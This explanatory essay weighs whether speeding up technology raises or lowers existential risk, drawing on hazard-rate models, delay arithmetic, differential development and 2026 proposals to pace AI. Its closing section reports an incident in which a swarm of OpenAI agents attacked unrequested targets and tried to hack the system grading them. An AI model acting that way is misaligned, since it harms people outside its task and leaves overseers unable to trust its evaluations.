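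*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models how a growing backlog of repairs affects a company. It becomes harder to decide which flaws are urgent, and an intruder who gets into one system can spread to others connected to it. Such a company may benefit more from reducing the connections between its systems than from finding flaws faster.

### When better defence creates danger

Defensive technology can make war more likely. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might be more willing to strike first, because it could hope to survive the retaliation. Its rivals may respond by building more missiles or by attacking before the shield is ready. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in 1972 partly to avoid an arms race.

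Similarly, a government might hesitate to release a contagious virus because the virus would infect its own people. A vaccine given only to its own population would remove that restraint. A vaccine that everyone can get doesn't create this danger, because the danger comes from unequal protection.

Moving the balance partway towards defence can also leave states worse off, according to a model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. Two states choose how many weapons to build and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less destructive. They do worst in between, when they need many weapons to deter an attack and the wars that do happen are large.

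The model measures the costs of weapons and war, not the chance of extinction, and a short war with engineered pathogens could still be fatal. But it implies that a country can make steady progress on defence and be worse off for years before it is better off. A uniform speed-up would shorten those years if the technology eventually gives defence a large advantage. If progress stops halfway, faster development only brings the worst period sooner.

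## Whether a richer society will buy more safety

Even if every new technology made the world more dangerous, growth could still lower risk by making people richer. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and a rich person has a better life to lose. As societies grow richer, they may therefore spend a larger share of their income on safety, or ban profitable technologies that a poorer society would use.

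Some economists think pollution rises while a poor country industrialises, then falls once people can afford to clean up. They call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft proposed a similar curve for existential risk. The time of perils would be when people are advanced enough to destroy civilisation but not yet rich enough to pay for preventing it.

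*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* finds the idea that richer societies buy more safety broadly consistent with data, and cites growth in spending on health services. But health care mostly protects the person who buys it, whereas preventing an existential catastrophe protects everyone, including those who pay nothing.

### How the model works

Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a planner who decides for the whole world how much consumption to give up for safety. A is still the level of technology, but it is now also the most that people could consume. The planner chooses x, a number between 0 and 1, and actual consumption is

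C = A × x

If x is 1, people consume everything they can. If x is 0.9, they give up 10%, perhaps by paying for pandemic detection or by leaving a risky production method unused. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

The exponent α is positive, so technology makes the world more dangerous unless policy changes. The exponent β determines how much giving up consumption reduces the hazard rate. If β is 2, giving up 10% of consumption cuts the hazard rate by 19%. The model requires β to be above 1, so the first sacrifices achieve more than later ones.

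It also requires β to be greater than α. Suppose α is 1, β is 2 and technology doubles. If people keep consuming everything they can, both consumption and the hazard rate double. If they instead hold consumption at its old level, x falls by half and so does the hazard rate. When β is greater than α, people can therefore always use progress to become safer without becoming poorer. If β were smaller than α, the hazard rate would rise even if people put all the gains from progress into safety.

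The planner weighs lost consumption against a better chance of survival. At first people are poor and the hazard rate is low, so the planner sacrifices nothing, and danger grows along with technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so the planner begins to lower x and the hazard rate starts to fall. This happens even if the planner discounts the future heavily.

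### Why survival depends on γ

The parameter γ (gamma) describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much as before if γ is 1, about 35% as much if γ is 1.5, and a quarter as much if γ is 2.

The planner gives up a percentage of consumption, though, and 1% is twice as many dollars once consumption has doubled. So if γ is 1, giving up 1% hurts as much as before. It hurts less as people get richer only if γ is above 1.

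Once the planner has begun to make sacrifices, the best policy keeps the hazard rate at

δ = C^(1−γ) / (β × v)

where v is the value of civilisation's future, as judged by the planner. If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much consumption can add to well-being, so v eventually levels off. The top of the fraction keeps shrinking as consumption grows, and the hazard rate falls fast enough for cumulative risk to stay finite.

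If γ is exactly 1, the numerator stays the same while v grows steadily, so the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for lasting survival. If γ is below 1, the numerator and v eventually grow at the same rate, so the hazard rate never falls below a certain level. The planner could make the world safer but prefers the extra consumption.

The table shows what the model implies for different values of γ, assuming technology grows by 2% a year, the planner discounts the future by 2% a year, α is 1 and β is 2.

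| γ | Value of an extra 1% of consumption after consumption doubles | Hazard rate in the long run | Long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% higher | Settles at 0.5% a year | Impossible |
| 1 | Unchanged | Falls in proportion to 1/t | Impossible |
| 1.5 | 29% lower | Falls by 0.4% a year | Possible |
| 2 | 50% lower | Falls by 0.7% a year | Possible |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies as evidence that γ is above 1, and describe estimates of up to 2 as standard. One infers γ from how people's working hours respond to pay. But the long-run result concerns people many times richer than anyone in these studies, and nobody can check whether γ would stay the same for them.

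### The simulated rise and fall of risk

The simulation uses the values in the table's third row. Year 0 is 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 is roughly the present. The starting level of technology is set so that a year of life today is worth four times a person's annual consumption, close to an estimate of five for the United States in 2019.

The hazard rate rises from 0.1% a year today to a little under 0.2% around year 100 and then falls, which gives the 65% chance of survival mentioned earlier.

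In this simulation, only about 0.03 of the total cumulative risk of 0.43 comes in the 25 years before the hazard rate peaks. The rest comes afterwards. At its long-run pace of decline, the hazard rate takes about 170 years to halve, so the time of perils lasts for centuries.

The sacrifices are also enormous. In the long run consumption grows by 0.8% a year while technology grows by 2%. A century after the peak, people consume less than a third of what they could. They are still much richer than people today, but it is hard to picture any government persuading its citizens to give up that much.

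With the simulation's values for the other parameters, survival also requires that technology eventually grow faster than the fifth power of time. If technology advanced by the same amount every year, the world would keep getting richer and its planner would keep buying more safety, but a catastrophe would still be certain in the end.

A policy response generally strengthens the case for speed in this model. Faster development still shortens the time the world spends at each dangerous level of technology. If people expect faster growth, they also have a more valuable future to protect, so they may accept stricter safety measures before the growth arrives.

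However, patience matters more than wealth. Late in the simulation, permanently doubling the level of technology would lower the hazard rate by about 13%, while halving the rate at which the planner discounts the future would lower it by about 43%. Patience may be hard to increase, since voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

### When the danger comes from new steps

If policy stays fixed, faster progress raises step risk when ζ, which measures how strongly the danger per year responds to speed, is above 1. A policy response can raise that threshold, because people who face more danger each year also give up more to reduce it. Once the planner has begun to make sacrifices, a brief speed-up lowers total risk as long as

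ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

In the simulation, where β is 2 and γ is 1.5, the threshold rises from 1 to 5. The table shows the simulated effect of briefly doubling the speed of progress. The middle columns compare the total risk of making the same amount of progress.

| ζ | Change in total risk if policy stays fixed | Change in total risk if the planner responds | Cut in consumption during the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
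| 0 | Falls by 50% | Falls by 50% | None |
| 1 | None | Falls by 43% | 24% |
| 2 | Rises by 100% | Falls by 34% | 43% |

The last row shows that the result can depend on a large cut in consumption. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous. The planner responds by cutting consumption by 43% for as long as the speed-up lasts, which lowers the yearly danger to about 1.3 times its old level. Without this cut, the speed-up would double the total risk.

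The threshold is lower for higher values of γ. If γ is 3, for example, the threshold is 2 instead of 5. When γ is high, the value of each remaining unit of consumption rises quickly as people cut back, so the planner makes smaller additional cuts in response to the extra danger.

The higher threshold applies only after the planner starts making sacrifices for safety. In the simulation that is about 25 years away, and until then the threshold stays at 1. The exact date matters little, because the real world already makes some sacrifices for safety. But the result is reassuring about a speed-up today only if safety policy is already responding to danger.

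It also depends on the model's strong assumption that a single sacrifice reduces the danger from everything going on at the time. Wastewater monitoring works this way, but each laboratory's own safety equipment does not.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula overstates how much doing everything at once reduces risk. They expect that in other plausible models, a policy response would not cause faster development to reduce step risk.

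### Thorstad's objection

In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, workers and scientists work in one of two sectors, one producing consumption goods and the other producing safety. Danger rises with the output of the first and falls with the output of the second. Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) gives examples to support the earlier objection that technology, rather than consumption, drives the worst risks. Burning more fuel makes climate change worse, but the danger from engineered pathogens grows with the ability to make and study biological materials, however much people consume.

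Thorstad also doubts that moving people into safety work would be enough. More workers could stockpile food in case of an asteroid strike, but deflecting a large asteroid would require new technology. Someone could use the same technology to steer an asteroid towards Earth, so safety research might add to the danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe their current model withstands Thorstad's criticism. In that model, technology now raises the hazard rate directly, which answers the first part of his objection. But by requiring β to be greater than α, they still assume that giving up consumption can reduce the danger faster than technology increases it.

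This is most plausible for technologies that do harm only when someone uses them, because a government can restrict their use. Once a method for making a dangerous virus is public, a government can't remove the danger by not using the method. It has to pay for defences that work. The new model is therefore a better answer to the point about consumption than to the doubt about whether more spending can always buy enough safety.

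### How much depends on the formula

In *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, an EA Forum review of the 2020 paper, Snodin found that the paper's main conclusions depended heavily on its formula for the hazard rate. One exponent in the formula set how strongly consumption raised danger, and another set how strongly safety work reduced it. If the first was much larger than the second, catastrophe was inevitable even with perfect coordination. Snodin considered this case plausible.

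These exponents might also change over time. If safety technology is weak today but becomes powerful later, someone who measured both exponents correctly today could wrongly conclude that humanity was doomed. People might also switch to safer kinds of consumption, which the formula didn't allow for. Snodin, who wrote the review in consultation with Trammell, concluded that the paper should change readers' minds "a bit, but not much" about its main results. He was more confident that a richer society would ideally spend more on its own survival.

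In the 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner address part of this problem. They show that, for state risk, faster technological growth makes survival more likely under a wide range of formulas, provided the planner's policy makes survival possible. In one of these formulas, each unit of consumption needs its own safeguards, and adding more safeguards makes it less likely that they all fail at once. With the simulation's growth rate and γ, the hazard rate then falls by 1% a year in the long run instead of 0.4%.

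But other formulas in the same range make a catastrophe certain even under the best policy. One example is a hazard rate proportional to A × x, where α and β are equal. The paper's claim that speed doesn't hurt is therefore better supported than its claim that wealth will eventually make the world safe.

### What governments spend

The planner in the model responds perfectly to danger, but real governments appear to spend far too little on safety. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) argue that ordinary cost–benefit analysis justifies much more spending, even without giving special weight to future generations. They estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% by at least 0.1 percentage points.

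A reduction of that size would save, on average, 340,000 of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so the benefit would be worth $3.4 trillion, more than eight times the cost. Even a government that cared only about its own living citizens should therefore be willing to pay the full cost.

This estimate depends on uncertain judgements about how well the spending would work. If the spending lowered the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, the benefit to Americans would be $340 billion, slightly less than the cost. The 1.85% figure comes from what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call Ord's "educated guesses".

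In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If that risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is.

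Jones then builds a fuller model, which justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases considered, even if future generations are given no weight. *Preventing the terminator scenario*, an article in an investment newsletter, reports that the model supports spending 5.9% of GDP a year if the effort would reduce the risk by 20% instead of half. If people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren, the figure is 29.5%.

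Actual spending is far lower. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risks of all kinds. One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion, or 3,000 times as much. Spending has grown since then, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think Ord's figure was far too low for their purposes, because it leaves out income lost to safety regulation and many measures that also protect against smaller disasters. But even if the true total were 100 times Ord's figure, 1% of US GDP would be 30 times as much.

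Governments might spend too little on safety for several reasons. Thorstad notes that safety benefits every country, so each would prefer to let others pay, and that short election cycles discourage long-term spending. Rivalry is another reason, because competing governments have a use for nuclear weapons that a single planner for the whole world would not, and growth makes the weapons easier to afford.

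Faster growth can make people safer even if governments spend too little on safety. Suppose governments always act as if the future were worth a tenth of its true value. Late in the simulation, the hazard rate would be about six times as high as under the best policy, but it would still fall as people got richer, and faster growth would still bring safety sooner.

The result changes if safety spending doesn't rise enough as society gets richer. If governments always devote the same share of income to safety, their safety budgets grow with the economy but x stays constant, so in the model the hazard rate rises with technology forever. As in the earlier case of an ever-growing hazard rate, faster development then makes catastrophe come sooner. To judge whether growth will make the world safer, it is therefore more useful to know whether the share spent on safety rises as countries get richer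 than how large it is today.

### Why this is not an argument against regulation

In the model, growth only makes people more willing to make sacrifices for safety, so 2PM overstates the result when it tells business readers that growth "builds its own seatbelts". Much of these sacrifices takes the form of regulation. Keeping x below 1 can mean forbidding companies to use a profitable technology because it is too dangerous.

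Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore say that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. One of the main ways faster development lowers risk in their model is that it "hastens the day when regulation is severe". They say that the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a reaction to calls for heavy AI regulation, might be read as opposing any large sacrifice for safety, and that their paper does not support that view.

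In some versions of the model, the best policy is so strict that consumption eventually stops growing, even though faster technological progress still makes survival more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to safety measures that hold back technology in general, and favour ones that target particular risks and do little to slow broader progress.

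## Whether there is a specific danger and a plan that needs time

The arguments about exposure, defence and wealth concern what faster development usually does, which is the best guide only for people who know nothing more about the case. Suppose faster development would be safer for nine technologies out of ten. People who can't tell the ten apart have some reason to speed up all of them. But once they know which one is the exception, they can't judge how fast to develop it from the other nine. If someone also has a plan for making it safe, the question becomes whether they can carry out the plan before the technology is developed.

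### When a delay is worthwhile

A delay is worthwhile if the later risk it removes is larger than the risk that builds up during the wait. McAleese applies this test to superintelligent AI, but it works for any step risk.

Suppose a new technique has a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe when people first use it. If it doesn't cause one, it will end other dangers that together now carry a 0.1% chance of such a catastrophe each year. Engineers have a plan for a containment system that would take ten years to build and test and would cut the 5% risk to 1%.

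| What people do | Added to X during the wait | Chance of catastrophe from the technique | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the technique now | 0 | 5% | 5.0% |
| Wait ten years and carry out the plan | 0.01 | 1% | 2.0% |
| Wait ten years without a plan | 0.01 | 5% | 5.9% |
| Carry out the plan, then wait another 20 years | 0.03 | 1% | 3.9% |

Waiting without a plan is worse than going ahead at once, because people live through ten more years of the other dangers and then take the same 5% risk. Waiting longer than the plan requires also prolongs exposure to those other dangers without reducing the risk any further.

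In general, let h be the hazard rate during the wait and D its length in years. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe from the technique without the plan, and p₁ the chance with it. The delay lowers total risk if

h × D < ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

The right-hand side is about 0.041 here, so a ten-year delay is worthwhile if the other dangers add up to less than about 0.41% a year. At 0.5% a year, as in the 40-year example, waiting for the plan would give a total risk of 5.8%, slightly worse than going ahead.

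The plan doesn't have to be certain to work. If it fails, people still face the original 5% risk after ten wasted years. With the other dangers at 0.1% a year, the delay lowers total risk if the plan has more than about a 24% chance of success.

Delaying a technology adds only the dangers that it would have ended. If the technique had no protective uses, ten years without it would add no danger. Slowing all technology adds far more danger, because it delays every defence at once.

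A uniform slowdown may not help the plan, because it delays work on the containment system as much as work on the technique. A slowdown helps only if the containment work keeps its old pace, or if much of that work takes the same calendar time however fast technology develops.

### What to ask of a plan

Naming a danger is easier than having a plan for it. Anyone who proposes a delay should be able to answer these questions:

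- What would people do with the extra time?
- Who would do it, and do they have the money and authority?
- Does the work need calendar time, or could more staff finish it sooner?
- Will the results still apply to the technology when it arrives?

If more staff could finish the work sooner, hiring them may be better than a delay, since it removes the same risk without the wait. A delay is most useful for work that more money can't speed up, such as watching for side effects that appear slowly or testing ideas that build on one another.

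The last question is hard to answer for AI. McAleese points out that safety researchers who experiment on the wrong kind of system may learn little about the one that matters. As that system gets closer, they can be more confident that they are studying the right methods. An extra year shortly before a dangerous step may therefore be worth more than an extra year much earlier.

The danger may also grow while people wait. If computers keep getting cheaper during a delay in AI development, more organisations will be able to build a dangerous system when the delay ends, including some that can't afford a safety team. McAleese suggests slowing hardware progress too, but this would be difficult because chip makers have strong reasons to resist.

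### The exchange of 2021

The writer Jason Crawford put similar questions to people who worry about existential risk in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (Crawford, 2021). He belongs to the progress movement, which studies how technological and economic progress happens and tries to encourage more of it. He compared humanity to passengers in a car. Both groups want the trip to continue, but people who worry about existential risk want better steering before the car goes any faster, while the progress movement thinks the car is already slowing down and wants to fix that first.

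Crawford thought technological progress was good by default, but that people should be "watchful for bad consequences and address specific risks". He accepted short moratoriums on a field while researchers worked out safety problems, and noted that geneticists had done this once or twice. He also supported work on AI safety and better safety in biology laboratories. But he worried that some people wanted to put progress on hold until humanity somehow became wiser, without saying how they planned to make that happen.

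Hardly anyone in the replies defended a general slowdown. Several people were unsure whether faster progress raised or lowered existential risk, but thought the effect was small compared with what targeted work could achieve. One pointed out that the world already spent about 2% of GDP on research and development while almost nobody worked on existential risk, so an extra dollar or researcher would probably do more good in the neglected field.

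Another commenter compared speeding up progress in general to buying a share in every company on the stock market. Some technologies reduce existential risk and others increase it, so someone who can tell them apart should be more selective about which ones to speed up.

A third commenter used a simulation to show that a small change in one assumption can reverse whether progress as a whole does more good than harm. It modeled the world as many projects of varying quality, with the best and worst having by far the largest effects. The harm from a bad project rises with the seventh power of how bad it is, while the benefit of a good one rises with only the third power of how good it is. Together, the projects do slightly more harm than good if the average one is 0.6 standard deviations better than neutral, and slightly more good than harm if it is 0.7. Nobody can measure the quality of the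 world's projects that precisely, so the commenter suggested looking for specific ways to manage risk while encouraging growth.

The most detailed case for delay in the thread was about biology. Its author thought that known technologies did not yet allow anyone to kill most of the world's population with biological weapons, although large secret programmes like the old Soviet one might have come close. If that ability arrived later, better AI, routine genetic sequencing to spot new pathogens, and stronger law enforcement might let people prevent it altogether or defend against it much more easily. The case for delay was strongest for the few lines of research that add most to the danger.

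Most of the questions about a plan have answers in this argument, since other people were already working on the defences. But the argument supports only a narrow delay, because slowing all of biology and computing would hold back sequencing and AI, two of the defences that the delay is meant to allow time for. The commenter added that even a narrow delay has to be a better use of effort than safer laboratories, support for treaties or general-purpose countermeasures.

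The same commenter was less keen on slowing AI. A delay would help if the danger from the arrival of advanced AI was falling with time, perhaps because of progress in safety research, but not if it was rising, perhaps because of worsening politics. Safety research and policy work were then so small that extra funding could achieve a lot. An attempt to slow the whole field would probably be weak and spread thin, and other countries might develop the technology anyway, perhaps less safely.

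The commenter was judging the options available in 2021, when no government or leading company was offering to slow down. Their reasons would be weaker if safety research became well funded or an effective agreement became possible.

### Two attempts at the arithmetic

In 2015 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker then closely tied to the charity evaluator GiveWell, built a model to estimate whether getting advanced AI sooner would make human extinction more or less likely. GiveWell's *Differential technological development* (2015) describes the model, which uses a survey from a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks. The median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%, with 5 percentage points of that coming from advanced AI.

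The model spreads the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, which is about 0.165 points a year. It also assumes that safely developed advanced AI will make all these other risks negligible. Getting AI a year sooner therefore removes 0.165 points of other risk. But researchers lose a year of preparation, and if this raises the risk from AI by more than 0.165 points, the world is less safe overall.

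The model contains no estimate of how much a year of preparation achieves. In the post's illustration, 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%. Each year would then lower the risk by 0.125 percentage points, so getting AI sooner would be slightly safer. If research could halve the risk in 15 years instead, getting AI later would be slightly safer.

The answer also depends on how large the danger from AI is compared with everything else. If the risk halves over 20 years, each lost year raises it by about 2.5% of its value. The table compares this figure with the increase in risk that would cancel the benefit of getting AI a year sooner.

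| Risk from AI compared with all other risks | Rise in AI risk that cancels the benefit | Safer choice if a lost year raises AI risk by 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as large | 11.8% | Sooner |
| About a third as large, as in the survey | 3.3% | Sooner |
| Equal | 1.2% | Later |
| Three times as large | 0.4% | Later |
| Ten times as large | 0.1% | Later |

The safer choice changes when the danger from AI is a little less than half the danger from everything else combined. Tomasik commented under the post that his own estimate of this ratio was close to ten, which under the model means he should not speed up AI.

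The post expresses little confidence in the survey, whose participants were probably more worried about catastrophes than most experts. Their 5% estimate for AI must also have depended on when they expected AI to arrive and how well people would have prepared by then, so it is a poor basis for judging how the risk would change with a different arrival date. The other risks are unlikely to be spread evenly over time. If advanced AI is due in 2050 and dangerous nanotechnology in 2060, getting AI even sooner would not reduce the danger from nanotechnology.

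McAleese's 2022 model favours delay much more strongly. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 50% if someone had built a superintelligent AI that year, and assumes that each year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. But a year's delay also adds 0.003 points of risk from nuclear war, climate change and other state risks, including 0.0001 points of natural risk. This total is roughly 300 times smaller than the reduction from research.

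McAleese thinks other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, could change the result. Ord's estimates for these add up to about an 8% risk this century, close to his 10% for AI. But the test is whether a delay adds more risk than it removes. Spread evenly over the century, 8% is 0.08 percentage points a year, only a twelfth of what a year of safety research removes in the model. About an eighth of the century's risk from these technologies would have to fall during a one-year delay to cancel its benefit.

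The two models differ most over how much a year of safety research achieves. McAleese puts it at one point, eight times the 0.125 points in the 2015 illustration. With McAleese's figure, delay is safer even if other risks are as large as the survey suggested, because a year's research removes 1 point of risk while the other risks add only 0.165. Delay is also safer with the 2015 figure, by a smaller margin, if other risks add 0.08 points a year. Speed is safer only if research achieves as little as the 2015 illustration assumes and other risks are as large as the survey suggested.

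Both figures for research are assumptions, not measurements. McAleese chose 50% as a value somewhere between 10% and 90%, and calls both this and the yearly improvement very uncertain. If researchers solve the easy problems first, each further year of delay will achieve less, until the benefit no longer makes up for the other dangers. Both models also predate the past four years of AI development, which may have changed every input.

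Both models change when AI arrives but keep the pace of everything else fixed, so they provide little evidence about a uniform speed-up. If all work went twice as fast, researchers would do twice as much safety work each year, and the other dangerous technologies would also arrive sooner.

### Changing the order instead of the pace

One advocate of progress asked people who think fast progress is dangerous to consider the seat belt. If someone had invented it ten years earlier, it would have saved thousands of lives, so faster progress can make people safer.

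Another advocate of progress replied that not every invention is like the seat belt. Manufacturers sold cars for decades before seat belts became common, and the harm came from that gap. If cars and seat belts had both arrived ten years earlier, people would have driven without belts for just as long. On this view, people should take as long as useful safety tests need but no longer, build protection into the first version of a technology, and favour research that helps defenders more than attackers, rather than choose between fast and slow.

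The physicist Michael Nielsen also stresses order. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) explains that whether an invention is catastrophic can depend on what the world already has. In his example, an effective shield against long-range nuclear missiles would have had very different consequences if it had come before several countries deployed such missiles instead of after.

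Differential technological development tries to choose the order deliberately. Sandberg describes three ways to do it:

- **Modify the dangerous technology.** In the 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks to prevent unauthorised use.
- **Protect people from it.** Airbags make crashes less deadly without changing how the car drives.
- **Replace it.** Solar power provides electricity without the emissions of coal.

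Solar power also shows that people can speed up a technology without a wartime budget. The price of a panel has fallen by about 20% each time the total number sold has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to about 11% of the original. Governments that bought panels early therefore made later ones cheaper for everyone.

In biology, Sandberg suggests better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Simple screening checks orders against a list of known pathogens, so it may miss a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. Better methods could catch more of these orders before the ability to design new pathogens spreads. Sandberg would also speed up work on vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses, including those that laboratories deliberately make more dangerous to study them. Cryptographers have already begun to replace codes that a powerful quantum computer could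 break, before anyone has built one.

In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a related proposal called "defensive acceleration", which emphasises building technologies that favour defence.

Sandberg expects this approach to work best when a protective technology acts directly on the danger, when people can easily tell whether it works, and when it improves something that already exists. The approach works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to trace. It also has an advantage over bans, because researchers welcome new funding for protective work but fight cuts to their own field.

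Some dangers may have no defence. Nielsen imagines a cheap recipe for creating a large black hole on the surface of the Earth. He thinks such a recipe is implausible, but if one were possible, the only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to it. He takes more seriously the possibility that tiny machines could copy themselves and spread out of control. Speeding up protective work would not help against a danger that has no defence, so people would have to rely on stopping or delaying the dangerous work.

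### When the dangerous and the useful can't be separated

The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that people can't sort technologies into safe and dangerous ones in this way. In a passage Nielsen quotes, he wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs". The person who proposed the seat-belt test similarly argued that the Romans could not have built a nuclear bomb without a great deal of other knowledge, and that faster progress in one field tends to spread to others.

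If so, money for protective research will also help dangerous research. That reduces the benefit, but doesn't necessarily remove it. In the pathogen example from the start, the chance of catastrophe is 19.7% at the ordinary pace and 2.0% if only vaccine research goes twice as fast. Suppose half of the boost spills over, so that virus research goes one and a half times as fast. The technique then arrives after about 13 years and the vaccines after 20, and the chance is 7.7%. If the whole boost spills over, both kinds of research go twice as fast and the chance is 10.4%.

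Cars also show that a field can advance quickly while its safety measures lag behind. Drivers went without seat belts for decades, even though belts needed far less new knowledge than engines did. Spillovers make it unlikely that one technology will get centuries ahead of all the others, but a gap of a few decades can cause great harm.

### When predictions of danger are wrong

A plan against a specific danger is useful only if people can tell which dangers are real. In *All of jasoncrawford's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments, Crawford wrote that "our ability to actually predict and control future risks is too low". He thought people knew much more about raising economic growth by a percentage point or two a year than about preventing an AI catastrophe, because economists have a long record of growth to study and policies to adjust. Someone replied that researchers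 can't run experiments on the whole world's GDP either, and accepted that safety work might be ten times as likely as growth work to be misdirected, but not a thousand times.

Many in the progress movement won't put a probability on such risks because they think there are too many "unknown unknowns", according to Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It's a Constructive Dialogue*. *The Crux*, an essay about the 2021 exchange, considers a stronger version of this view, in which nobody has thought of any of the big risks. Work on known risks would then be misplaced, and people should instead keep progress going and build institutions that can react quickly when a danger appears.

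Predictions about technology have a poor record. Sandberg recounts that Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, was asked whether it would make war more terrible and answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to design stealth bombers.

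Some dangers are easy to foresee. Physicists knew long before the first nuclear weapon that a nuclear reaction releases vastly more energy than a chemical one. An experiment that makes a virus spread more easily is clearly dangerous, whatever else it achieves. Sandberg thinks prediction is most reliable when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly.

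A delay can also be worthwhile when the prediction is doubtful. In the containment example, suppose there is only a 50% chance that the danger is real, and a 50% chance that the plan would work if it is. The ten-year delay then leaves the total risk roughly unchanged, because it adds about one percentage point of other risk and removes about one point of risk from the technique. If either probability were lower, going ahead would be safer.

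Relying on a quick reaction works only if there is some warning. People can react to a small outbreak or an accident that kills a few hundred people, but not to an existential catastrophe that has already happened.

### When one actor can defeat a delay

A delay may need every group's cooperation, in which case a single group can end it. Suppose each group able to develop a dangerous technology has an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to go ahead. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% with ten groups, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. Sandberg calls this problem the unilateralist's curse and notes that it works in favour of protective projects, since a useful vaccine can go ahead with one funder even if 99 others wrongly turn it down.

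Past attempts to hold back technologies suggest when a delay can last. In the 1990s, the United States failed to stop the spread of strong encryption because anyone could copy the code and send it abroad. But in 1995, governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them in battle. Sandberg finds that bans work best when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can enforce the rules. None of the bans he examined worked perfectly, but a delay meant to allow time for a plan has to last only until the plan is complete.

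A country that slows down alone may also lose the chance to slow down later. In *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts, Shulman argues that if the United States slowed its AI development without a binding agreement, other countries would close the gap, and Americans would have less room to pause when the systems became more dangerous. For example, a country that is two years ahead and pauses for 18 months keeps a lead of only six months. If its most important safety work needs a year just before the final step, it can no longer finish that work without falling behind.

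Someone replied that a pause could have the opposite effect. The other country might pause too because it felt less pressure to hurry, or it might gain such a large lead that it could be more careful than either country had been before. Shulman thought both outcomes possible but less likely. He added that a slowdown tends to come early, when it achieves less than it would near the dangerous step.

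## A worked case: proposals to pace advanced AI

In 2021 no government or leading company was offering to slow AI development, but by 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies had called for a slower pace, and more than a thousand of their employees had asked the US government to prepare for one.

Proposals to pace advanced AI would slow the work that makes AI systems more capable while work on safety continues or speeds up. Someone who thinks it is safer to speed up dangerous and protective work equally can therefore still support them. But a slowdown would also delay some protection, since more capable AI could help people develop vaccines or fix software flaws.

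### What people proposed in 2026

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people could understand or control them. The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The tools would let society gain time, if it needed to, for dealing with new risks, improving security and supervising AI more closely.

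This identifies a danger but gives little detail about the plan. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi quotes a commentator who found the list "a little vague" and suggested more concrete uses for the time, starting with much better interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model). The danger is also uncertain. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much it would speed up capabilities.

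Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

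Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) adds principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over the whole job of building their successors. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how people build it. If he is right, extra time can reduce the step risk, which it could not do if the odds were fixed.

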